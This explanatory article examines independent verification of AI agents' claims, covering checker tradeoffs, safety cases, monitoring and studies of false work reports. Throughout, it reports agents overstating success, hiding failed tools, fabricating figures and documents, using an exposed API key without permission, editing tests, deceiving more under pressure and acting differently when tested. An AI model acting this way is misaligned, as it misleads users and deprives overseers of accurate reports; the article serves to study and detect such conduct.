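# The tradeoff between safety and usefulness when an AI agent's claims are independently verified

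## What it means to check an AI agent's claims independently

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and then reports the result. Whoever set the task usually reads only the report, and some of what agents report is false. An independent check tests a claim without relying on the agent's own account. Such checks catch false claims that a reader of the report would miss, but they take time and money and sometimes reject good work.

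Consider a programmer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug: an invoice program prints the wrong date on anything issued late in the evening. Some minutes later the agent reports that it has fixed the bug and that all tests pass. (A test, in software, is a small program that runs part of the code and compares the outcome with the expected one.)

If the programmer accepts the report, she knows only that the agent made those two statements. Asking the agent whether it is sure may help, since it may run the tests again and find a failure. But if it answers yes, that answer can be wrong for the same reason as the report, such as a skipped test run or a misread log. If she re-runs the tests herself on a fresh copy of the code, the output never passes through the agent, and she learns whether the tests pass on this version of the code.

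Passing tests do not establish that the bug is gone. The tests may never have covered late-evening invoices, or the agent may have rewritten the test that did. To confirm the fix, a reviewer needs the test files from before the agent started work and a new test that reproduces the bug. The new test should fail on the old code and pass on the new code.

A claim is any statement by an agent that can be true or false, so one sentence can contain several claims. A false report is a claim that is untrue, whether or not the agent meant to mislead. A lie is a false report made when the agent had information showing it was false. Suppose the agent ran the tests, saw them pass, and then made an edit that broke something. If it then reports "All tests pass", that is a false report but not a lie. If its last test run showed two failures, the same report is a lie. This definition avoids the question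 of what a model can intend. A person with a full log can often work out what information the agent had, but intention is much harder to infer.

OpenAI has disclosed cases of its own. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes one of six that the company published in September 2026, in which a model was answering routine questions about earnings figures in a California county. The model used an exposed API key (a password for a software service) without permission, still failed to find the figures, made some up and presented them as facts from a legitimate source. This was a lie in the sense just given, because the model's own search had not found the figures. Later that month, OpenAI dropped the planned release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, in part because it was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken, according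 to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Incidents that a company chooses to disclose can't establish how common false reports are, but they show that the problem is real.

### What makes a check independent

A check can be more or less independent, depending on where the evidence comes from, who or what examines it, and whether the agent can alter the record.

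In another of OpenAI's incidents, an unreleased agent had to name lakes larger than five square kilometres and supply a web citation. Engadget reports that it found the right answers but could not supply the citation, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited that page. Following the link would have been worthless as a check, because the page would have matched the agent's answer even if that answer had been wrong.

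A milder problem can arise in ordinary code review, where programmers normally review a proposed change to a project, known as a pull request, before merging it. An agent that submits code attaches its own explanation of what it did and why. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI, who argue that reviewers who read this explanation tend to go along with the stated intent. The reviewer is separate from the agent but still sees the work through the agent's description of it. The researchers also point to a slower problem. Agents write tests and documentation as well as code, and reviewers judge later work against these, so an agent with a consistent blind spot will write tests that share it.

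The Oxford and SaferAI team reached these conclusions by applying hazard-analysis methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants to a generic AI developer, which they pieced together from public disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This kind of analysis can identify ways for review to lose its independence, but not how often that happens. Still, the precautions it suggests are easy to take. A reviewer can form a view of the change before reading the agent's explanation, and can keep at least some tests that no agent wrote.

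Replacing the checker helps only to the extent that the new one makes different mistakes. A second copy of the agent's model, given the same files, may well misread them in the same way.

Checks after the fact usually rely on a transcript, the log of what the agent did and what came back. TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models* reports that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes to itself to hide errors from its user and made up historical data to cover its mistakes. A checker who took such notes as evidence would still be relying on the agent's own account. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that OpenAI now recommends storing transcripts where nobody can change them, for instance in write-once storage. This prevents the agent from altering the record and staff from editing it by accident,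 but it does not make what the agent writes true. The programmer with the invoice bug still needs the output that the test machine recorded, not the agent's summary of it.

### A thousand claims

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. A checker examines all of them, so its coverage, the share of claims it checks, is 100%. Of the claims it checks, it flags as false 80% of the false ones (its catch rate) and 4% of the true ones (its false-alarm rate). These numbers are invented to illustrate a general pattern.

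| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| True claims | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| All claims | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Without the checker, 5% of claims are false. Among the claims it accepts, about 1.1% are false (10 in 922). This reduction is the gain in safety, if we measure safety by how many false claims go undetected.

The checker also flags 38 true claims. These make up nearly half of its flags, even with a false-alarm rate of only 4%, because true claims outnumber false ones by 19 to 1. Each percentage point added to the false-alarm rate flags another 9.5 true claims, while each point added to the catch rate catches an average of only half a false claim more. When the agent is more accurate, a larger share of the flags are wrong. If only 5 claims in 1,000 are false, the same checker catches 4 of them and flags about 40 true ones.

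Usefulness is how much correct work gets done per unit of time and money, compared with running the agent unchecked. If the user throws flagged work away, 912 of the 950 correct pieces remain, which is 96%. Checking also costs money. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives an estimate that OpenAI's internal monitoring system adds 20% to the computing it monitors. That system looks for dangerous behaviour rather than false claims as such, but if we use its figure as a stand-in and count computing as the only expense, usefulness is 0.96 / 1.2, or 80%. Ten false claims still get through.

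Now suppose the user wants fewer than ten missed false claims and sets the same checker to flag anything doubtful. If the catch rate rises to 96% and the false-alarm rate to 20%, the checker misses 2 false claims but flags 190 true ones, and usefulness falls to 0.8 / 1.2, about 67%. The checker wrongly flagged roughly one true claim for each of the first 40 catches, but 19 for each of the next eight. A stricter setting increases safety but reduces usefulness because a checker finds the obvious falsehoods first, and most of the claims that look only slightly doubtful are true.

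The best available combinations of safety and usefulness form what economists call a frontier. On the frontier, a user can have fewer undetected false claims only by giving up usefulness. A stricter setting moves the user along the frontier, but a better checker shifts it, so the user can have fewer undetected false claims without giving up usefulness.

Checking fewer claims is another way of moving along it. If the checker examines a random half of the 1,000, at the original rates, it catches 20 false claims and flags 19 true ones. That leaves 30 false claims undetected: 5 that it examined and missed, and 25 that it never looked at. In general, for N claims of which a share p is false, with coverage c, catch rate r and false-alarm rate f:

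- undetected false claims = N × p × (1 − c × r)
- true claims flagged = N × (1 − p) × c × f

Independence between checkers matters when a user adds a second one. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of false claims, and the user flags any claim that either one doubts. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 4%, or 2 of the 50 false claims, but raise about 74 false alarms. If the second checker is effectively a copy of the first, the pair still misses 10, and the user pays for a second check that catches nothing more.

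Other definitions of safety and usefulness suit other purposes. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, often models developers as having limited willingness to give up usefulness for safety, and its *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* lists several definitions. One measures usefulness by how fast the developer progresses compared with a developer that ignores the danger from its own AI. Another, from research on controlling untrustworthy models, defines safety as how well things are expected to go if the model is scheming (secretly working against its developer), and usefulness as how well they are expected to go if it is not. Under this definition, an honest mistake that the checker misses reduces usefulness, whereas if safety is measured by counting undetected false claims, the same mistake reduces safety.

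### Checking as part of a safety case

Ten undetected false claims may be tolerable in an invoice program but not in software that controls a power station. Engineers in safety-critical industries address such questions in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the position that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

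Checking can support such an explanation with the argument, roughly, that even if the agent lied, a check would expose the lie before it did harm. This holds only if the check covers the claim in question, recognises the lie, and produces its result before anyone acts on the claim. If these three conditions are independent, the share of lies that checking stops is coverage times catch rate times the share of catches that come in time. With full coverage, a catch rate of 80% and half of the catches in time, checking stops 40% of lies.

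The catch rate in this argument has to be the rate for lies. A checker that catches 80% of honest mistakes may do worse against an agent that has enough information to know its claim is false and may also know something about what the checker looks for. An average catch rate is also not enough if the lies are concentrated in areas the checker covers poorly.

Existing monitoring covers a lot of activity, but the results can come late. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI says it monitors around 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with the review arriving about 30 minutes later. Anthropic also monitors sessions after they end, and humans there read roughly thirty summaries a week. A risk score can therefore arrive after a colleague has merged the pull request. A half-hour delay is harmless if the change waits in a queue until the afternoon, but far too long if it goes live immediately.

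In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI calls for developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It concedes that it is hard to be as rigorous about AI models as about aviation or nuclear power.

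Several of the guidelines address the premises above. The Indian Express lists live monitoring with high recall (another name for the catch rate) and an alert system that can page a person on call and automatically pause a run before it leads to harm, which addresses timing. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company, which is where a programmer with an invoice bug would use the agent.

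Thezvi welcomes the list but doubts that carrying out all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard prevents it. This would help because a developer that records only the lies that did damage has no count of the ones it caught, so it cannot calculate a catch rate. Even a full count of catches leaves out the lies that nobody noticed. A developer would have to estimate those by planting known false claims among the true ones and seeing how many the checker finds.

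By November 2026 OpenAI was using other safety measures in addition to training. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) it reported that it had introduced safety cases and now monitored its frontier models across most internal and external deployment settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. This monitoring covers the agents' activity rather than their claims. A monitor that looks for break-ins, for example, may not check whether the tests passed. OpenAI also relies on several layers of protection, so its safety argument does not depend on monitoring alone.

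OpenAI acknowledges that its requirements slow the release of models. Under one of them, Help Net Security reports, when monitoring turns up a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to determine that the alert is a false positive. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A false alarm that takes 40 minutes to clear up therefore stops the work, as a real violation would.

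## How often agents' reports are false

The example of a thousand claims assumed that 5% were false, but the share may be several times higher in real coding sessions. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, took a random sample of 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. They selected one report per session and kept the 435 that clearly described the agent's own work. One author checked the claims in each report against the log of everything before it, and another verified the result. Of these reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

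A claim counts as unfaithful if the log contradicts it or does not establish it. This is broader than "false", because an unsupported claim can still be true. The 37% is also a share of reports, each of which contains several claims. About a fifth of the individual claims were unfaithful, judging by the accuracy scores that Yang and colleagues published for an automatic detector.

### What coding agents get wrong

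Yang and colleagues sorted 339 claims from a second set of sessions into four categories, with a few claims in more than one. In these sessions, a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted the problem. Most of the claims, 235 (69.3%), overstated success. In 45 (13.3%), the agent misreported something it had observed, such as a count of 14 pending tasks when there were ten. In 42 (12.4%), it gave a faulty technical explanation. In 28 (8.3%), it credited real evidence to the wrong thing. For example, one agent reported that its fix was live and healthy when the healthy result was for an older version of the software.

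Agents overstate success in several ways. In 110 claims, the agent said a job was complete when part of it was missing. In 71, it promised behaviour that the code failed to deliver in at least one situation the promise covered. In 56, it treated an intermediate result, such as a test against a simulated service, as proof that the whole thing worked.

In one case, a pull request conflicted with the rest of the project. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests, all of which passed, pushed the result and reported "Done". But the pull request still showed conflicts, and the user asked why. The agent had pushed its work to the main repository, while the pull request drew on an outside contributor's copy of the project. After some failed attempts, the agent pushed the same work to that copy, and the conflicts disappeared. Re-running the tests would not have exposed the false report, because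 the tests really did pass. The user found the problem by looking at the pull request.

Sorting out a case like this took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6 minutes). The classification covers only problems that a user noticed, so it probably overweights the visible ones. A user is more likely to spot a missing feature than a wrong explanation of why a bug occurred.

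### Claims to have read everything

Some claims, such as having read every file, are easy to check against a log. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on five review jobs: planning a software team's next stretch of work from its backlog, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service was ready to ship. All the jobs were feasible, and the files were short enough for each model to take in at once. Each model did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three that involved code.

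A file counted as read if a single line unique to it appeared in the output of the agent's tools. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. A separate model then compared each report with the list of unread files. The agent falsely claimed a full review in 53% of the incomplete runs, did not mention the gap in 27%, and admitted it in 20%.

| Model | Runs with a file unread | Of these, false claim of a full review | Of these, gap not mentioned |
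|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% |
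| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% |

Smyth and colleagues call a run misleading if the agent either falsely claimed a full review or didn't disclose that its review was incomplete. By that measure, between 59% (Claude Opus 5) and 96% (GPT-5.6-luna) of each model's incomplete runs were misleading. Only the explicit claims are false reports in the strict sense, and they occurred in 36% of all runs. Grok-4.6 rarely made such claims, so a checker that tested only the statements in its reports would pass most of its incomplete reviews. To catch undisclosed omissions, a checker has to compare the work with what the user asked for.

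The researchers had also planted between one and four defects in each set of files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. The obvious explanation is that they had read less. Agents reported 83% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and 2% when they had not. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more (77%), but their users knew there was more to review.

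Delegation did not solve the problem. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents, which are copies of an agent that take on part of a job. Requiring subagents increased the number of complete reviews, but when a review with subagents was still incomplete, the agent did not disclose this in 83–100% of those runs, depending on the model.

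### Blocked tasks and invented results

The review jobs were long but possible. When a task is impossible, agents often invent a result. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on five groups of tasks, 200 in total, that could not be done as instructed. In the first group, the tools for reading a file were broken. In the second, the file did not contain the answer. The third paired an unreadable file with a readable one of a similar name. The last two required the agent to download a document and work with it without a download tool, and in one of these groups the document also did not exist.

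When their reading tools were broken, agents did not mention the failure in an average of 62.5% of tasks, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. When the file lacked the answer, they gave a definite answer in 76% of tasks. In 54%, they answered from a similarly named file without saying so.

In one logged case, an agent had to find a dose of the drug Xarelto. It logged "Dose found: None", then picked a specific number and added a plausible explanation. An agent that fails to download a document may write one itself, save it under the requested name, and analyse it as though it were the original. A user who checks only that the file exists would not detect the fabrication. This happened in 45% of the tasks where the document did not exist, even though the researchers did not count a file as fabricated if there was any hint that it was synthetic.

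Guo and colleagues tried several wordings of the task on three of the worst-performing models, and the wording made a large difference. Removing the requirement to answer in a fixed format cut the rate of unreported failures from 88–95% to 48–73%. An agent that has to choose between options A, B and C has no obvious place to say that a file would not open. Explicit instructions not to guess and to report problems also helped, but the three models still concealed failures in 25–50% of tasks.

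How often agents deceive can also depend on their circumstances. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on two versions of 1,532 tasks, identical except that one added a reason or an opportunity to deceive. For instance, an editor might warn that a missed deadline could mean replacement, or a system might accept the agent's own word that it had reviewed something. The average rate of deception rose from 10% to 51% in tasks that involved reporting the output of tools, and from 31% to 87% in long tasks where new facts arrived along the way. Grok 4.5's rate on the long tasks rose from 3% to almost 100%, which shows that a model that rarely deceives under neutral conditions can still do so often under pressure.

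For coding tasks the average rose from 10% to 37%, but this average includes agents that manipulated the tests as well as agents that made false statements. Xu and colleagues suggest that the rate with inducements was lower in coding than elsewhere because tests can expose differences between what an agent claims and what it did. That would support the use of independent checks, but the coding tasks differed from the others in many ways, and the experiment did not isolate the effect of the tests.

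### What developers report

Developers also measure false claims of completed work, but the figures in their system cards (the safety documents that accompany a model's release) are hard to compare with the figures above. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol by having it continue past ChatGPT conversations, and estimated that it would misrepresent the completion of work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI compared many behaviours in this test without statistically correcting for their number. When it simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way, the rates typically differed from those in real use by a factor of 1.5. Comparing two simulated models removes some of that error, but perhaps not all.

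In simulated coding work inside OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously misaligned actions more often than its predecessor. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives the longest bar in OpenAI's chart as about 0.25% of coding tasks. This is far below the rates above, but the chart covers only behaviour a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission. OpenAI lists overclaimed success among the behaviours that are usually low-severity, so the chart would leave out most false reports. Across more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, OpenAI reports roughly half as many flags for higher-severity behaviour for GPT-6 Astra as for Sol, but false reports may not have fallen by the same proportion.

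Anthropic tests honesty by asking a model to summarize the transcript of a coding session that contains failures a user would probably miss. According to Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog that cites Anthropic's system card, Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Yet in the experiment by Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 misled the user in 75% of its incomplete reviews. One possible reason for the difference is that the failures in Anthropic's test appear in the transcript, so the model only has to mention them, while an agent that has skipped a file has to notice that something is missing.

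### Lies and errors

The evidence that agents lied rather than made errors is strongest in *DecepEval*, because Xu and colleagues gave the agents the relevant facts. If a tool reports that a file does not exist and the agent says it downloaded the file, the agent had information that contradicted its claim. Agents also had such information in the study by Guo and colleagues when broken tools returned error messages. It is less clear whether agents lied in that study's tasks with an irrelevant file, since an agent might have misread the file and thought it contained the answer.

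Claims of a full review are harder to classify. The agent had a record of every file it had opened, and Smyth and colleagues count only claims that this record contradicts. But the record doesn't list the files the agent left unopened. To find those, the agent would have to compare the list of files with its own actions, and a careless agent that never did so would produce the same report as one that knew it hadn't read everything. Subagents add to the difficulty because the main agent may have seen only their summaries. As Smyth and colleagues note, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The main agent may then be making an honest error even if the subagent lied.

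Agents sometimes make false claims even when they have the information to check them. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. They compared the factual claims in the emails with the simulator's records and found 137 false claims about payments, such as a claim to have sent money. The agents could have checked all 137 with a banking tool that listed recent transactions. In 73% of these cases, the agent had read that list within the preceding simulated day.

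Many of these payment claims therefore count as lies, whether or not the agents intended to deceive. Li and colleagues had a model check the agents' reasoning for deceptive intent. It found none in the 131 emails that contained false factual claims and had reasoning available. Two other models found deceptive intent in four of 127 emails and five of 105. All three models saw only summaries of the reasoning, so they may have missed some cases. Even full reasoning might not show whether an agent intended to deceive. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes internal signs of concealment during some forbidden actions when the model's written reasoning gave no hint of it.

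Another 70 false claims concerned transfers of products, which the agents had no tool to confirm. These claims could be lies or failures of memory. The agents were also emailing competitors rather than a user, which gave them reasons to mislead that a coding assistant does not have.

The 37% from real coding sessions includes both lies and errors. Some of those claims contradicted what the agent had already seen, while others went further than its evidence allowed. It can be clearer in individual incidents that the agent lied. An AI monitor at OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol changed a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, "even though it knew it had not". The script had just inserted the expected answer. But this is one model's summary of another's behaviour, and we can't tell from a single case how common such lies are.

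### Why test rates may not apply to ordinary use

Most of these rates cover only tasks in which something went wrong. Suppose an obstacle blocks 5% of an agent's tasks and the agent conceals the failure in 60% of those. Then 3% of all tasks end in a concealed failure. Guo and colleagues measured a rate like the 60%, but they did not estimate the share of tasks that are blocked, which depends on where people use the agent.

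Researchers also design tests to bring out the behaviour they want to study. Smyth and colleagues found that simpler sets of files did not reliably produce false claims, so they used larger sets with evidence spread across many files. They developed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its developer. They also warn against applying their rates to all agentic tasks. In *DecepEval*, half of the tasks contain an inducement to mislead. Some of these inducements are close to orders, such as a demand to preserve the original conclusion without reopening a review.

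Tests could also understate how often agents' reports are false in ordinary use, because agents may be more careful when they suspect a test. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and OpenAI says that this limits what its alignment evaluations of GPT-6 Astra can show. In one experiment, Claude Opus 5 behaved differently when the test became too obvious. When Xu and colleagues raised the number of inducements in a task from one to four, deception fell from 59% to 19%, while outright refusals rose from 24% to 57%.

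Because the sample of real sessions avoids most of these problems, its 37% figure is the best available guide to ordinary coding work. But the sample covers only coding, so a company that uses agents for bookkeeping or medical records would need to sample its own reports.

### How the rate affects false alarms

Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the log. On 2,356 claims from real sessions, it caught 87% of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the faithful ones. When the same model was simply asked to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 4.2%. About a fifth of the claims in the sample were unfaithful, and about 91% of the detector's flags were correct. That share would be lower if fewer claims were unfaithful, as it was for the checker in the example of a thousand claims.

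If a share p of claims is false, and a checker has catch rate r and false-alarm rate f, then the share of its alarms that are false is f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + rp]. With the detector's rates held fixed, 1,000 claims would give the following results:

| Share of claims that are false | False claims caught | True claims flagged | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 174.0 | 17.9 | 9% |
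| 5% | 43.5 | 21.3 | 33% |
| 1% | 8.7 | 22.2 | 72% |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 22.4 | 96% |

If 0.1% of claims are false, a reviewer would have to check about 27 flags to find one false claim, and might well stop reading them carefully. A higher catch rate would barely help, since the detector already catches most false claims. If 1% of claims are false, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2.2% to about 0.9% for half the flags to be correct.

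The real figures could be worse than those in the table. As agents improve, the remaining false claims will probably be less obvious, which would also lower the catch rate. Some false alarms are worth a user's time, though. In one report, the agent said that installing a software package had created a file, as it normally does. The human annotators accepted the claim, but the detector flagged it because nothing in the log confirmed that the file existed. A user who needed the file might have wanted to check that it was there.

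## What a check can examine: records, re-runs and a second model's judgement

The log could not show whether the installed file existed, but checking the disk would have. A check can compare a claim with a record of what happened, repeat the work or inspect its result, or have another model judge whether the claim is correct. These methods can verify different kinds of claims and fail in different ways.

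### Receipts for tool calls

When a language model needs a tool, such as an email search, it sends a request to ordinary software called the runtime, which performs the search and returns the result. The runtime can therefore keep a record that the model cannot alter. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) describes a system in which the runtime issues a receipt for every tool call.

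The receipt lists the tool, the time, the number of results and some key facts, such as who sent an email. It also includes hashes of the request and the output (short fingerprints that change if the data changes). The runtime signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees. The model then writes its answer, labels each claim as, for example, a direct result, an inference or a statement that nothing was found, and cites the receipt that supports it.

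A program compares the agent's claim with the signed receipt for its search. If the agent says that Alice sent five emails, the program looks up the receipt, verifies the signature and checks that the recorded count is five. If the agent says that Alice sent none, the receipt has to show an empty result. If the cited receipt doesn't exist, the agent invented the search. For an inference such as "Alice seems stressed", the program can confirm only that the search returned emails from Alice.

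Basu tested the system on 1,800 simulated responses in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. The system caught 94% of invented tool calls, 91% of false statements that nothing was found, 89% of wrong facts and 88% of wrong counts. It did less well on inferences presented as facts (82%) and invented web sources (78%). It wrongly flagged 4% of the clean responses and added about 12 milliseconds to each response. Fetching a cited web page again takes longer, at 200 to 500 milliseconds.

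These rates are best treated as approximate. Basu gives an overall catch rate of 91%, but the six rates average 87%, and the two figures should match because the benchmark contains 200 errors of each type. Basu also reports a catch rate of 94.2% for invented calls, which would be 188.4 errors out of 200. That is impossible unless the figure averages several runs.

False alarms may be much more common outside simulations. Maxwell (2026), in *Epistemic Guard*, tested another receipt system on 60 live responses from two models. The system flagged 25 of the 26 responses with unsupported claims, but also 13 of the 34 sound ones, a false-alarm rate of 38%. The receipts probably didn't cause the false alarms, since they were all valid in a separate test with 40 tool calls. Interpreting the agent's prose is harder. To check the sentence "I've updated the settings", a program has to recognise a claim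 about a completed action, work out which settings the agent means and find the matching receipt.

Only actions that pass through the recorder get receipts. As Maxwell notes, an agent with direct access to a command line can act without leaving a receipt. A tool that wrongly reports success also gets a valid receipt. In Basu's test, 98.7% of the claims in the system's highest trust category were correct, and most of the errors came from the tools themselves.

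An intact record may also fail to support the claim. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether records were intact and whether they supported the claims. Their system rejected all 144 receipts in which the researchers had altered something structural, such as a quotation or the order of events. But it accepted all 16 unsupported claims that shared wording with their sources. The researchers expected this because their rule for support required only that the source contain at least half of the claim's words. Under that rule, "the drug reduced deaths" would pass against a source that reads "the drug has not reduced deaths". A stricter rule that looked for conflicts between claim and source still accepted about 7% of unsupported claims in a larger test.

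### Tracing a reported number

When agents write research papers, a number can also be in the record without meaning what the paper says it means. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined papers that nine agents had written on open scientific problems. The researchers labelled 211 reported results by hand and could not trace 53 of them to an appropriate source. In 47 of these cases, the number was in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. One paper, for instance, reported the result of a single run as the average of three.

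Searching the files for the number therefore achieves very little. This test accepted all 158 traceable results, but also 50 of the 53 untraceable ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also asks whether the number belongs to the result the paper describes:

1. It finds every entry in the agent's result files that rounds to the reported number.
2. It scores each entry by how many words its label shares with the text around the number in the paper.
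3. It repeats the scoring with up to ten slightly different numbers, and certifies the claim only if the real number beats them all and its score is high enough.

One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The checker certified this number because an output file contained the value 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the agent's files. The checker did not certify that result because the best match was a configuration setting.

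Of the 85 claims that the checker certified, 78 (92%) were traceable. But it certified only 23% of claims, after adjustment for the way the researchers had drawn their sample. The other claims were not mostly false:

| | Certified | Not certified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable | 78 | 80 | 158 |
| Not traceable | 7 | 46 | 53 |
| All claims | 85 | 126 | 211 |

A user who treated "not certified" as "false" would catch 46 untraceable claims (87% of them) but also reject 80 traceable ones, a false-alarm rate of 51%. The false-alarm rate would be higher in complete papers, around 65%, because the researchers deliberately oversampled certified claims.

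The checker misses traceable claims for reasons that have little to do with their truth. If a sentence contains several numbers, its words may match any one label less closely. A file may also list many similar results, or a vaguely labelled entry may score higher than the right one. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore recommend that a person review the uncertified claims.

Better record-keeping would help more claims pass. The checker certified 76% of the numbers in four papers by OpenAI's Astra, but only 8–17% for seven of the nine agents. The researchers suggest that agents insert values into a paper directly from the result files instead of retyping them. Certification does not show that the experiment was sound. The result files are also less secure than a signed receipt because the agent can write to them. It could invent a result, save it under a suitable label and get it certified.

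### Repeating the work and inspecting the result

A perfect record of an agent's actions may not show what those actions achieved. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, replayed 45 sequences of agents' commands on small live computer networks. The commands achieved the goal in 32 cases and failed in 13. A checker given only the commands and their immediate responses approved none of the 45, because a router can accept a new setting without the change reaching the rest of the network. When the researchers' system took new readings from the routers, it judged all 45 correctly.

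The readings have to come from the right source and the right time. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues prepared 27 sets of readings that looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, had been swapped for other records or predated a fault. A checker that looked only at the content accepted all 27, while one that applied rules about the source and age of each reading rejected them all.

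Re-running the work is a more demanding test. The checker starts from the same inputs, ideally on a fresh copy of the system, and compares the new result with the reported one. This is straightforward for a calculation or a set of software tests, but it takes longer than reading a record. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, re-running a task took 16.88 seconds, while rechecking the saved record took 1.31 milliseconds. Some work, such as sending an email to a customer, can't be repeated. A re-run also can't show what happened the first time, such as whether the agent read every file before writing its review.

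An inspection can go wrong by searching the wrong place. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, checked ten claims by an agent that it had fixed some code. For four of them, they did not find the fix in the file the agent had named. The relevant code was in a different file in two cases and in a folder that the search had not covered in a third. In the fourth, the code was within the area searched, and the researchers could not reproduce the reason for the failed check. Ten claims are too few to estimate a rate, but these cases show that a check can fail even when the relevant code exists.

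Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, address this problem by having a model search for the evidence. Their system checks agents that operate phones and computers through the screen. After the agent has stopped, the verifier first identifies which apps, folders and databases are on the device. It then turns the user's instruction into a list of requirements. For example, if the user asked for one video, the device should contain exactly one new video. The verifier chooses a check for each requirement, such as taking a screenshot, reading a file or querying a database, and uses the result to decide where to look next.

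The software around the verifier records each observation and its source. It distinguishes "attested" evidence, such as a file on the device, from "asserted" evidence, such as the agent's statement that it has finished. The agent's statement can suggest where to look, but it can never satisfy a requirement. When the verifier has access to the device, fixed rules then determine the verdict:

- A requirement is met if at least one lasting piece of attested evidence, such as a stored file, confirms it.
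- It is unmet if two separate checks refute it.
- Otherwise it is unknown.

The task succeeds if every mandatory requirement is met and fails if any is unmet. The verifier abstains if none is unmet but some are unknown. In one test, an agent reported success after recording three clips when the user had asked for one video. Two simpler checkers accepted the report, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media storage and rejected it.

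Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with a judge that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot. They tested both on phone tasks (AndroidWorld), desktop tasks (OSWorld) and tasks in scientific software (ScienceBoard).

| Test | Tasks VeriCUA decided | Accuracy on those tasks | Failed tasks VeriCUA accepted | Failed tasks the screenshot judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 82% | 95.1% | 7.7% | 15.4% |
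| OSWorld | 78% | 88.7% | 13.9% | 27.9% |
| ScienceBoard | 70% | 91.6% | 5.4% | 24.8% |

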